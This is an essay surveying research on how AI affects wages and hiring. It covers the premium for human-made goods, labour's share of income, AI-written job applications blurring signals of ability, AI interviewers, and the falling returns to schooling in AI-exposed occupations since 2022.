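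### Experiments on exclusive goods

Rising incomes would not help workers if richer buyers were equally happy with a machine. Imas argues that they would not be, since people want things partly because other people want them and can't have them. This desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison.

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested whether people would pay more for something when others were barred from buying it. In the experiment, 118 people from a university stated the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die in front of everyone to decide who would lose the chance to buy one. The median bid was $5 among people who kept the chance, and $2.50 in sessions where nobody lost it.

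Imas's essay says that willingness to pay "roughly doubled", which fits the median in that experiment, but the paper's introduction gives an increase of nearly 50%. The safer figure is probably 50%, because the median rose from $4 to $6 in an online experiment with 100 people and an art print. A larger online experiment suggests a reason for the increase. Bids rose with the number of people who might lose their chance at the print, unless bidders knew that those people wanted it less than they did.

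The T-shirt and the print were the same whether or not anyone was excluded, so these experiments tested the effect of scarcity, not of human work. Firms can create scarcity without employing more people. Imas and Madarász note that some limited-edition trainers sell for 800% to 1,000% more than similar versions, and a company whose factory had no workers could still limit production to 500 pairs.

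In later research, Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints and varied how much AI had contributed to them. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas thinks bidders regard anything AI helped to make as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller promises. He made a stronger claim in his interview with Patel, that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints, though in both accounts exclusivity adds more to the value of human work.

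### Labels and real payments

Psychologists have often found that people like the same work less when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews such studies of paintings, music and news headlines. Labeling a work as AI-made lowered ratings even when people said they could not tell human and AI works apart. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, a connection with its maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind.

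It is less clear that people will pay for these things. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they did not have to spend any money. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson had 654 people read part of a short story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They labelled it as human work for some readers and as AI work for others, then measured how much money and effort readers would give to finish it. People said they preferred human stories, but most gave as much time and money under either label (Abel and Johnson, Stuff, 2025).

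In experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued human art more only when they saw it next to art labelled as AI-made. The experiments used 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. This suggests that a gallery selling both could charge a premium for human work that a gallery selling only human work could not.

The most direct test so far found no human premium. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market in simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers started from a basic game, such as a version of Pong, and improved it through three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI model also wrote instructions to the same agent, but in a single attempt and without testing the result. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play an improved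 game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. A computer then drew a random price, which buyers paid only if it was below their stated maximum, so they had no reason to misstate that maximum.

In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI and 37 cents for games designed by amateurs. The second study recruited professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and other buyers rated their games above the amateurs' but below the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that chance easily explains. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference either. Buyers had noticed the label saying who designed each game, since they recalled it correctly for 93% of games.

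But the human designers had also worked with AI, so buyers were choosing between some human involvement and none. The buyers never met the designers, and playing a game for a minute for less than a dollar brings little status. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between makers and buyers might create a preference that a label doesn't. They expect their results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books.

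Together, the experiments suggest that people will pay extra for a unique object with a known maker, but little or nothing extra just because a person was involved. Illustrators and game designers who sell to strangers therefore have little reason to be reassured by Imas's argument.

### What customers do in shops and taxis

Evidence from ordinary businesses is thin. Imas's main example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and used fewer staff, then reversed course. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay in its cafés. The company is now hiring more baristas per store.

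This is weak evidence that customers pay for people, because Starbucks changed several things at once. Customers may have valued the comfortable seats or shorter queues rather than contact with baristas. According to Lichtenberg, Starbucks's stated policy is still to expand AI wherever it helps staff and customers, and drop it elsewhere. Hiring more baristas also doesn't mean paying each of them more.

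By contrast, Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, writes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that many people already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver. He expects nearly everyone to do so eventually. A reader replied that a taxi passenger arrives either way, whereas some activities become different activities without other people. Trammell accepts that some such cases exist. People spend more in total watching humans play chess than watching computers, although the computers play far better.

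In the Patel interview, Imas says economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational. He wants surveys of what people would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with one task left to a person. Lists of relational jobs are guesses until somebody collects such data for many services.

### Whether art prints can stand for nursing or law

An art print is worth more if nobody else can have one, but few patients would value a nurse more because the patient in the next bed had none. Patients also seldom pay nurses themselves. A hospital, insurer or government decides how many to employ, and it may choose cheaper care even if patients would prefer a person. But patients may want a human nurse much more than buyers want a human artist, since people found sympathetic replies less supportive when they thought AI had written them.

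Legal clients mostly want to win, and they want somebody to be liable if the advice is wrong. Imas agrees that licences and regulation will keep people in some jobs that have no relational element. Trammell thinks these rules will last only until AI-run institutions prove more efficient. If lawyers keep their jobs because of licences, the extra pay goes to people who can get through law school, which still rewards reasoning and diligence more than charm.

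The two reasons for keeping a person, fear of lawsuits and customers' wish to deal with a human, are easy to confuse. Lichtenberg describes a data scientist at a medical nonprofit who used ChatGPT to build a cancer survival calculator in about a month and then saw it stall in legal review. Lichtenberg attributes the delay to the relational side of the work, but an institution's fear of being sued, unlike a patient's wish to talk to a person, could disappear with a change in the law.

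### Whether the preference will last

People may prefer human therapists and teachers now because they are not used to AI ones. Attitudes to what is proper to buy and sell have changed before. When life insurance appeared in 19th-century America, many people condemned it for turning death into a commercial transaction, according to Willemyns in *At least you're likable*. Life insurance later became an ordinary purchase.

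In the Patel interview, Imas argues that natural selection should preserve or even strengthen the preference for dealing with other people, because those who have it are more likely to find partners and have children. But selection takes many generations, so the argument is little help in predicting wages in the 2030s or 2040s. Selection also favours wanting human friends and partners, and people who want those may still want a machine to do their physiotherapy. Imas presents the evolutionary argument as one consideration in a complicated question, not as a prediction.

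### Trammell's doubts

Trammell's essay asks what happens to labour's share of income in the long run, once machines can do everything except be human. He begins with the case for a high share. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and services and L the quantity of work that people want from a human. A version of his formula for how well off people are is

well-being = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

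N is the most satisfaction people can get from machine-made things, and 1 is the most they can get from human work. Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is e^(−K/N) for machine output and e^(−L) for human work. The table fixes L at 1 because the supply of people is limited.

| Machine output (K) | Share of spending on human work if N stays at 10 | Share if N grows in step with K |
|---|---|---|
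| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In the middle column, people have so much of everything machines can make that more of it is nearly worthless to them, so they spend almost all their money on human work, even though it adds little to their well-being. In the last column, machines keep inventing new things worth having, such as better medicines and entertainment nobody has thought of yet, and the share spent on human work falls almost to zero.

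Trammell thinks the last column is more realistic. People today spend almost nothing on singers as a share of income, because they also want cars and smartphones. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted instead that people would get enough horses, cheese and yurts and then spend their money on singers. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

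He gives a second example to show that limited supply does not protect a product. The Coca-Cola Company can limit how much Coke it makes, but the original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, because other companies kept inventing alternatives.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, since education, care and hospitality are already large sectors. He also argues that machine-made goods replaced artisans' work when most households could barely afford a shirt, and that richer households may return to handmade things. Trammell replied in a comment that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are as rich, because new products will exist by then. Similarly, an American on $40,000 a year does not spend like a medieval lord.

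The historical evidence is hard for both Trammell and Imas to interpret. Hubmer found that labour's share of American income had fallen over recent decades, even though richer households favour labour-intensive goods, because technology kept creating new uses for machines. Trammell takes this as support for his view. Imas told Patel that the fall may come from changes in accounting, and cited a paper in which Atkinson found no fall using consistent methods.

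Trammell also points out that enjoying human work takes time. An evening at the theatre can't be spent on something else, and a dish cooked by a human chef takes the place of another. If machines make the alternatives much better, people may turn down human services even when they are free, as most commuters would turn down a free horse. This matters more directly for pay in the near future than the argument about new products, because it can affect one service at a time. It applies strongly to entertainment and weakly to a nurse visiting a patient who is in bed anyway.

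His essay is mainly about labour's share of income, and he expects that wages may well rise in absolute terms even as that share falls. Nurses could therefore live comfortably even if he is right. His argument counts more strongly against the idea that most income will go to human services.

### Many sellers and a few stars

A preference for human service does not necessarily raise the wage premium for any trait, because every worker is human. If customers only want a person to serve their coffee, nearly every adult could compete for the job.

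Pay for that job depends on what other work people could do. In the shirt example, piano teachers got a raise because they could have left to make shirts for good money. If machines made shirts without workers, employers would not have to compete with shirt makers for teachers. All 100 workers would want to teach, and their pay would depend on how much the machines' owners and everyone else chose to spend on lessons. Cost disease raises pay in human services only while workers can find well-paid work elsewhere.

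Telephone exchanges gradually replaced their human operators between 1920 and 1940. Most of the operators found other work, but at lower pay, according to research that Imas described to Patel. The same could happen to analysts if AI displaces them faster than care homes and cafés add well-paid jobs.

Exclusivity makes this problem worse for Imas's argument. His experiments suggest that people pay more for what others can't have, but a sector that employs tens of millions has to serve almost everyone. If every family had a personal trainer, having one would no longer be exclusive. The premium would go instead to the few trainers whom others wanted and couldn't get, and the same would happen in other lines of work.

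How much these workers could earn depends on whether their work can reach many people at once. Suppose ten podcasters compete for a million listeners. If listeners spread evenly, each podcaster has 100,000. If 70% choose the best one, the other nine average about 33,000, even if they are nearly as good. A therapist who is slightly better than her colleagues may charge more, but she can see only about 25 clients a week, so she can't take all of theirs.

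Willemyns expects this steepness even in tiny markets. AI makes it cheap to produce things for small audiences, so the number of niches should grow, but the best fountain-pen reviewer will still have a much larger audience than the tenth-best. More niches therefore create more winners without helping the people ranked below them.

Trammell considers a future in which labour's share doesn't fall, but only because of a few top entertainers, while typical wages shrink as a fraction of the economy. He compares this to what happened with horses. People still breed and pay for racehorses but keep far fewer horses overall. Imas's sector could grow in that way and leave most workers poorly paid relative to the economy.

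### Which traits it would reward, and whether that is fairer

Different kinds of relational work reward different traits. Care work rewards patience, reliability and attention to other people's moods. Selling to an audience rewards charm, originality and often looks. Willemyns expects the winners to be people with strong social skills who can make an audience feel that it knows them. She also cites Girard, a French philosopher, to argue that people compete mainly with others in their own world, so a chef envies other chefs and not senators. If she is right, there will be many rankings with different rules, and someone who does badly in one can try another.

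She doubts that rewarding charm would be less fair than rewarding intelligence. She puts the heritability of IQ at 50% to 80%, that of social skills at about the same, and that of conscientiousness at about 60%. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. On this view, the new economy would replace one set of unearned advantages with another. She cites the philosopher John Rawls and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who agreed on little else, as both holding that nobody deserves the talents they were born with.

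Children of wealthy parents learn how to behave at dinners and interviews, so an economy that rewards manners might favour them more than one that rewards exam results. Willemyns isn't convinced, because YouTube stars such as MrBeast and PewDiePie succeeded without upper-class polish. But a few of the most successful people on the internet are poor evidence about everyone else. They also won over mass audiences by themselves, while a private banker or a maître d' must appeal to rich clients.

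One of Willemyns's readers replied that unequal rewards should be judged by whether the people at the bottom have a way to share in the gains, not by where talent comes from. Rawls accepted unequal rewards if they benefited those people. Governments can teach reasoning to millions, build schools and universities around it, and let people enter at many points. The reader found it much harder to imagine doing the same for charisma, networks or being interesting.

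The reply is strong for charisma but weaker for social skills in general. Sociability rose much too fast among Finnish conscripts for genes to explain it. Something in their upbringing or schooling made the younger men more outgoing, although nobody has shown that a school could do this on purpose. Persuasion also seems partly teachable, since the elite debaters who came back after coaching did somewhat better. Many of the largest relational jobs, including nursing and teaching, require training that colleges already provide on a large scale.

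Schools also give people credentials for what they learned. A nurse can use her licence in a new city, but a waiter has to show each new employer that he is charming. Charm is also harder to judge without prejudice. An examiner can mark an algebra paper without seeing the student, but customers who pay for a pleasant person may find some accents, ages and faces more pleasant than others. Employers will have a commercial reason to hire according to those preferences, and rejected applicants will find it hard to show that the decision was wrong.

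## Hiring data and the signs of ability

Employers can pay extra for ability only if they can recognise it. Before hiring, they mostly judge it from signals such as degrees, references and cover letters. AI can now write the cover letter and sometimes feed applicants answers during interviews. If this hides the differences between applicants, the pay premium for intelligence could fall even though employers want intelligent people as much as before.

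### What makes a signal work

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a signal can reveal ability, using education as his example. The same reasoning applies to a cover letter. Suppose a strong programmer needs half an hour to write a letter that addresses the details of a particular job, while a weak one needs two hours because he has to work out what the job involves. If each values an hour at $20, the letter costs the strong programmer $10 and the weak one $40. If a good letter improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth $25, only the strong programmer will write one, so the employer can tell them apart even if the job involves no writing.

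The letter is informative only because it costs the two applicants different amounts. If it cost everyone $10, all applicants would write one, and if it cost everyone $40, none would. AI that drafts a good letter in a minute brings both costs close to zero, so both programmers send one. The employer then has to treat them alike, which helps the weak programmer and hurts the strong one. Neither has reason to stop sending letters, because an applicant without one would look worse than the rest.

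### Proposals on a freelance site

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this reasoning on Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The study covered about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. The researchers used a language model to score more than 1.6 million proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one fitted the job. They used click records to measure how long each freelancer spent reading the job post and writing.

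Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting her bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on each application. But the same freelancer's proposals scored higher when she spent longer on them, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

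In April 2023 the site added an AI tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the scale, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the freelancers who spent longest on them tended to score lower. For jobs posted after March 2024, a higher-scoring proposal was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted how well the freelancer did the job. Scores varied more than before, but clients had less reason to care about the differences.

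To estimate how this changed who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it without informative proposals. In the simulation, clients hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%. Clients were no worse off, because lower prices made up for weaker workers.

The 19% and 14% are therefore simulated effects, not counts of who got hired before and after ChatGPT. They probably overstate what had happened by 2024, since clients still gave some weight to a good proposal then. The simulation also gives clients no new way to judge applicants. The reputation and other characteristics that clients could already see explained only about 3% of the differences in freelancers' ability. Strong freelancers also couldn't easily win jobs by charging less, because they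 tended to have higher costs.

In this model, ability means any trait that clients value and that a freelancer's effort on a proposal reveals. Clever freelancers would score well, but so would careful or especially keen ones. The loss of informative proposals may therefore have hurt diligent people as much as clever ones.

### When AI makes applications more informative

Employers rarely learn whether they were right to turn an applicant down. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which the researchers knew each writer's real background. People with experience in either data science or management consulting wrote application letters for both kinds of job, first on their own and then with ChatGPT. Entrepreneurs did the same with pitches for an industry they knew and one they didn't. Evaluators with relevant experience then judged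 whether each writer had worked in the field.

When the writers could use ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%, and their demand for more expensive checks, such as background investigations, rose by 6% to 9%.

AI can also make applications more informative. Suppose an expert's letter rates 4 out of 5 and a novice's rates 3. The letters become harder to tell apart if AI raises them to 4.3 and 4, but easier if it raises them to 4.8 and 3.2. ChatGPT had the second effect among writers from non-English-speaking countries, helping experts more than novices. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to work with the tool, while novices did not. A better model might need less help from the writer, so the experts' advantage may not last.

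Recruiters may also look past the parts of a letter that AI improves. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI helped weaker applicants write better letters but did not get them more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more. If they can tell which letters those are, writing well without AI could still be rewarded to some extent.

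### Credentials and ratings on Upwork

AI cannot rewrite a freelancer's past ratings as easily as her cover letter. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examined whether signals like ratings also lost value. The study followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, another large freelance site, through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

The researchers predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win each quarter, using her description of herself, her credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), her reputation on the site, and her hourly rate. They measured each factor's contribution by adding it to every possible combination of the others and averaging the change in the prediction. They then compared work with high AI exposure, such as translation, with work that had almost none, such as audio production.

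After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

The 7.8% does not by itself show that clients cared less about skill. The four contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts, measured against the average, and freelancers in the most exposed work were winning about 7% fewer contracts. Their contributions had to fall by about that much in total, even if clients valued skill as much as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, and put more weight on the rise in price's contribution despite the overall fall, and on how evenly the loss was spread across the other three.

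Two other tests were more direct. In the most exposed work, contracts for freelancers whose profiles had been most valuable before ChatGPT fell about 6% further than those for other freelancers, and about 10% further in the final year. Contracts also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheap ones, by about 3% over the whole period, which could be due to chance, and by about 8% in the final year.

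Siddiq and Zhang interpret these results as commoditization, an idea from *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026). When technology standardises a job, the result depends less on who does it. A firm can then replace workers more easily, so they have less bargaining power, and wages can fall even though each worker produces more. For example, if a novice and a veteran can both produce an acceptable translation with the same tool, a client has little reason to pay the veteran's rate.

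Some of the narrowing may have other causes. Siddiq and Zhang identified strong freelancers by a score closely related to how many contracts they had been winning, and people who have been doing unusually well tend to do less well later. Comparing exposed with unexposed work removes this effect only if it is the same size in both. The profiles and rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so they don't show exactly what clients saw in 2021.

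The mix of jobs was changing too. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) found that AI-related jobs on Upwork had much larger budgets than other jobs. On hourly contracts, clients bought many more hours for AI-related jobs, while hourly rates differed much less. Siddiq and Zhang count contracts, not hours, so a strong freelancer who replaced five small translation jobs with one long AI project would appear to be in less demand. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they concede that they can't fully separate changes in how clients judge freelancers from changes in the jobs on offer.

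### What employers use instead

Job applications have become more numerous and less informative. On Freelancer.com, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that about 60 can arrive within minutes. Cover letters also used to show which applicants wanted the job, as an economist points out in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter*. An employer with 250 applicants needs to know who wants the job almost as much as who can do it.

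Many employers have responded by talking to applicants more. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by the software company Greenhouse, in which more than half had added an extra human interview. Interviews favour people who speak easily and look confident, and the deepfake hiring experiments showed that they also favour attractive people, at least in some jobs. If employers replace letters with interviews, the premium for charm and looks could rise even if the jobs' requirements stay the same.

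Video interviews give less protection against AI than in-person interviews. In a survey by Britain's Institute of Student Employers, 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by applicants, including unauthorised use of AI, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026). That figure includes unproven suspicions and every kind of cheating, so it is a poor measure of how many applicants cheat. A recruiter quoted in the article looks for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language, but nervous people and people speaking a second language also pause and sound stilted. In another survey, 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates whom they took for AI, according to Cawley's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (2026). Sounding spontaneous may now help applicants get hired even if it doesn't help them do the job.

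None of these studies tested referrals or work trials, though both could become more common. Referrals favour people who know somebody at the firm and have a pleasant manner. Paid trials come closest to the work itself, and Galdin and Silbert suggest more short contracts so that employers can see how people work. Trials reward skill and reliability, but they suit people who can afford a few weeks without security. If workers can use AI during the trial, the employer also learns how well they use it, which may be what matters.

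Degrees are harder to fake than cover letters because they take years and a university vouches for them. They reward reasoning and diligence, but they also favour people whose families can afford them. The Upwork results give no sign that clients began to rely more on degrees, since credentials lost about as much weight in hiring as self-descriptions did. Students can also use AI for coursework, so a degree earned since 2022 may show less about the graduate than an older one.

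### AI interviewers

AI can also conduct interviews, which lets a firm talk to every applicant. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes employers adopting AI interviews for that reason. The best evidence on how well they work comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), which studied about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, and every applicant then took a test of language and analytical skill. Human recruiters reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to make an offer.

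Applicants interviewed by the AI got offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for the others, a 12% increase. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the hired workers were no less productive. They attribute the AI's results to consistency, since it kept to the interview structure while still responding to each applicant, whereas human recruiters vary in how they run an interview.

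Recruiters gave higher marks to applicants the AI had interviewed, mainly because fewer of them got low marks. But in their decisions they relied less on those marks and more on the language test, perhaps because they trusted a conversation less when they hadn't taken part in it. This kind of hiring would favour people who test well over people who get on with recruiters, and so help preserve the return to cognitive ability. It doesn't seem to have let in people with poor social skills. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says the hired applicants did well with customers, and he thinks the AI interviews brought out information that predicted this.

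The experiment covers one kind of job and the first months of employment. The AI may do worse in senior jobs, where interviewers can't use a fixed guide. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026), a University of Georgia article, reports a study in which AI interviewers couldn't tell when candidates exaggerated. Such interviews would reward boastfulness, though the problem is older than AI. *Better Together* (2025) cites research in which 60% of job seekers admitted claiming in-demand skills they didn't have.

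*Better Together* also tested AI interviews in real hiring. Recruiters who saw a report on each applicant's AI interview chose people with weaker résumés but stronger assessed skills than recruiters who didn't. This should help able people who lack a prestigious university or employer on their résumés. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of invited applicants completed it. Someone who wants this job is more willing to spend that time than someone applying for a hundred, so by Spence's reasoning, finishing the interview may show interest as a tailored letter once did. It would no longer do so if applicants could have an AI answer the questions.

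The time is also harder to find for people with jobs or children, and strong applicants may avoid the process. When Jabarian and Henkel gave applicants a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer, but they had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a person. People already in work tend to avoid companies that use AI interviews (Cawley 2026, *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*). A firm could therefore judge its applicants more accurately and still hire worse people, because the best candidates did not apply.

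### Skill that is worth less or skill that is harder to see

AI could have made skill worth less by making the work of strong and weak workers more alike. Or it could have made skill harder to see by making their job applications more alike while their work still differs. Able people could recover their extra pay through a supervised test or a trial if skill is only harder to see, but not if it is worth less.

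The shift towards cheaper freelancers on Upwork fits both explanations. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, cheap workers also win more jobs when clients can't recognise ability, even though ability matters just as much to the work. Siddiq and Zhang used the shift for a different purpose, to show that clients had not simply started to treat high prices as a sign of quality.

The reduced weight of credentials and ratings is better evidence that skill is worth less, because AI can't easily forge either. If clients only distrusted what applicants wrote, they should have relied more on the rest of the profile. But the contributions of credentials and ratings to hiring fell partly because there were fewer contracts. Ratings may also have become less informative, since a five-star rating for work done with AI reveals less about the person who earned it.

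Freelancers' performance after hiring helps separate the explanations better. On Freelancer.com, doubling the time spent on an application was associated with a 3.5-point higher chance of a five-star finish before ChatGPT, and a 3.2-point higher chance after March 2024. Careful freelancers still did better work, but clients could no longer identify them from their proposals. This suggests that skill mainly became harder to see. However, the later period includes only 1,659 hired freelancers, and AI has since become much better at coding, so the gap in work quality between careful freelancers and others may have narrowed.

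Employers' spending on screening is another clue. A firm that thought all candidates would do equally well with AI could save money by hiring the first applicant. The evaluators who wanted more background checks and the employers who added interviews behaved as if differences between people still mattered, though some of the extra interviews are probably meant to catch fake applicants rather than find the best real ones.

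Tracking pay over workers' careers would be a slower but stronger test. If AI has only weakened the signs of ability that employers use in hiring, able people hired since 2022 should start on ordinary pay and earn more than their colleagues within a few years, once employers have seen their work. If skill itself is worth less, their pay should stay close to their colleagues' pay. Payroll data can show pay by age and occupation, but this test also needs a measure of each worker's ability from before the job, such as the Swedish military's test scores.

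An experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers could show randomly chosen employers applicants' results on a supervised skills test and measure how much more those employers offer high scorers. Comparing jobs that AI affects heavily with jobs it barely affects would show whether employers value skill less or just find it harder to identify. The test would have to measure the skills the job needs now. For example, an employer might reasonably ignore a score for writing code unaided but offer more to applicants who reliably find errors in AI-written code.

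## Pay and employment since 2022

Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet, but surveys, payroll records and job advertisements now cover more than three years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the American jobs most exposed to AI, an extra year of schooling raises pay by less than it used to, and firms employ fewer people in their early twenties. Researchers disagree about whether starting pay has also fallen, and about how much of the change AI caused.

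### What a year of schooling pays

The return to schooling is a rough guide to the return to ability, because able people tend to stay in school longer. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) tracks the return to schooling from 2018 to June 2026 in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. It ranks occupations by an exposure score that predates ChatGPT and compares the most exposed quarter, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

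In the exposed jobs, the return to a year of schooling fell from 7.5 to 6.9 log points, while in the unexposed jobs it stayed at 1.7. A log point is 0.01 in the logarithm of pay, or about 1%. In an exposed job, someone with a four-year degree now earns about 32% more than a non-graduate in the same occupation, down from 35%. The estimate leaves out any change in how much schooling helps someone get into law or software.

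Levy Yeyati and colleagues think AI competes with knowledge that people can write down and teach. In a hypothetical example, a graduate has 12 units of such knowledge and a colleague with less schooling has 10. If AI gives each of them another 10, the graduate's lead shrinks from 20% to 10%.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues use years of experience as a rough measure of skill that comes from practice, like that of Wong's nurse. The pay gain from another year of experience rose early in careers and fell later. It was 0.26 log points larger than before for someone three years into working life, about the same at fifteen years, and 0.12 log points smaller at twenty-five. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that judgement became more valuable while routines that older workers had built around earlier technology lost value.

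The early-career gain, like the accounting clerks' raise, may partly reflect a change in who is employed, if firms now hire fewer young people and pick the best. The schooling result has a similar weakness, since employers use schooling as a signal of productivity. If AI helps them identify productive workers sooner, they will pay less for a degree even if the knowledge behind it is worth as much as before.

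The survey also doesn't record exact pay for the highest earners, which makes pay in exposed jobs hard to measure. Until early 2023 it recorded anyone earning more than $2,884.61 a week (about $150,000 a year) as earning that amount. It then began recording them at an average for top earners. A lawyer on $250,000 would therefore appear to have had a large raise even if her pay stayed the same. This affects 11.5% of the observations in exposed jobs and 0.7% in the others, so the change could make education look more valuable in exposed jobs after early 2023.

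Levy Yeyati and colleagues treated these earnings as unknown amounts above the limit. When they used the recorded figures instead, they found a smaller fall in the return to schooling in the later years. Absawy (2026) used the same survey but reported a rising education premium, perhaps partly because of the treatment of top earnings.

### The college wage premium

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín calculate that the college wage premium across the whole economy fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). These figures are differences in log pay, so graduates' pay advantage over non-graduates fell from about 87% to about 78%.

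Economists usually separate the effects of supply and demand on the premium with a rule of this form:

change in premium = (growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) / σ

Here σ measures how easily employers can replace graduates with other workers. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 1.6 and the supply of graduates grows 1% a year faster than that of other workers. If relative demand stayed the same, the premium would fall by about 2.5 log points in four years. It actually fell by 5.1, so relative demand for graduates must also have fallen, by about 1% a year. Using similar accounting, Azar and colleagues find the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that begins in 1914.

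Azar and colleagues estimate that AI exposure accounts for about 28% of the fall in the graduate pay premium, though they call this estimate noncausal. By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure lowered an occupation's pay by 0.086 on the logarithmic scale. For that to explain 28% of the fall, or 0.014, graduates' jobs must score about 0.17 higher on exposure than nongraduates' jobs. The remaining 0.037 needs another explanation. Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract, doubts that AI is driving the change.

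The college wage premium rose from 39% in 1980 to 79% in 2000 and then stagnated, long before ChatGPT was released (McKay 2025, *What happened to the college wage premium?*). *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao 2025), which uses data up to 2023, attributes the stagnation mainly to technology raising the demand for skill more slowly than before.

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) argue in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, much as Beaudry and colleagues do, that technologies need fewer skilled workers as they age. They add that the flow of new technologies slowed in the 2000s. In their model, the skill premium begins to fall in the 2010s. If they are right, some of the fall since 2022 would have happened without AI.

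Other figures for the premium differ because they compare different groups of people. The College Board, an American education organisation, puts the gap between full-time workers with four-year degrees and those who finished only high school at about 60%, and says it has been stable for decades. Official data for 2024, quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *College Graduates Are Down But Not Out in the Job Market* (2026), show median earnings 98% above the high-school level for people with master's degrees and 154% above for those with professional degrees such as law and medicine. After a small fall from these levels, graduates would still earn far more than people who finished only high school.

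### Pay in exposed occupations

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) also compares occupations directly, using official wage statistics and a large database of online profiles and job advertisements compiled by the company Revelio. It covers industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. The table shows how pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure has changed since 2022 relative to pay in one at the 10th.

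| Measure of pay | Change in relative pay |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, official statistics, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Estimated starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Estimated starting pay, junior positions | −7.5% |
| Estimated starting pay, mid-level positions | −3.2% |
| Estimated starting pay, senior positions | No clear change |

Pay for junior positions fell for workers of all ages, including those over 40, and not only for recent graduates. The official figures show no matching fall in employment. The gap in official wages was wider in 2024, at 6.7%, so it has not grown steadily.

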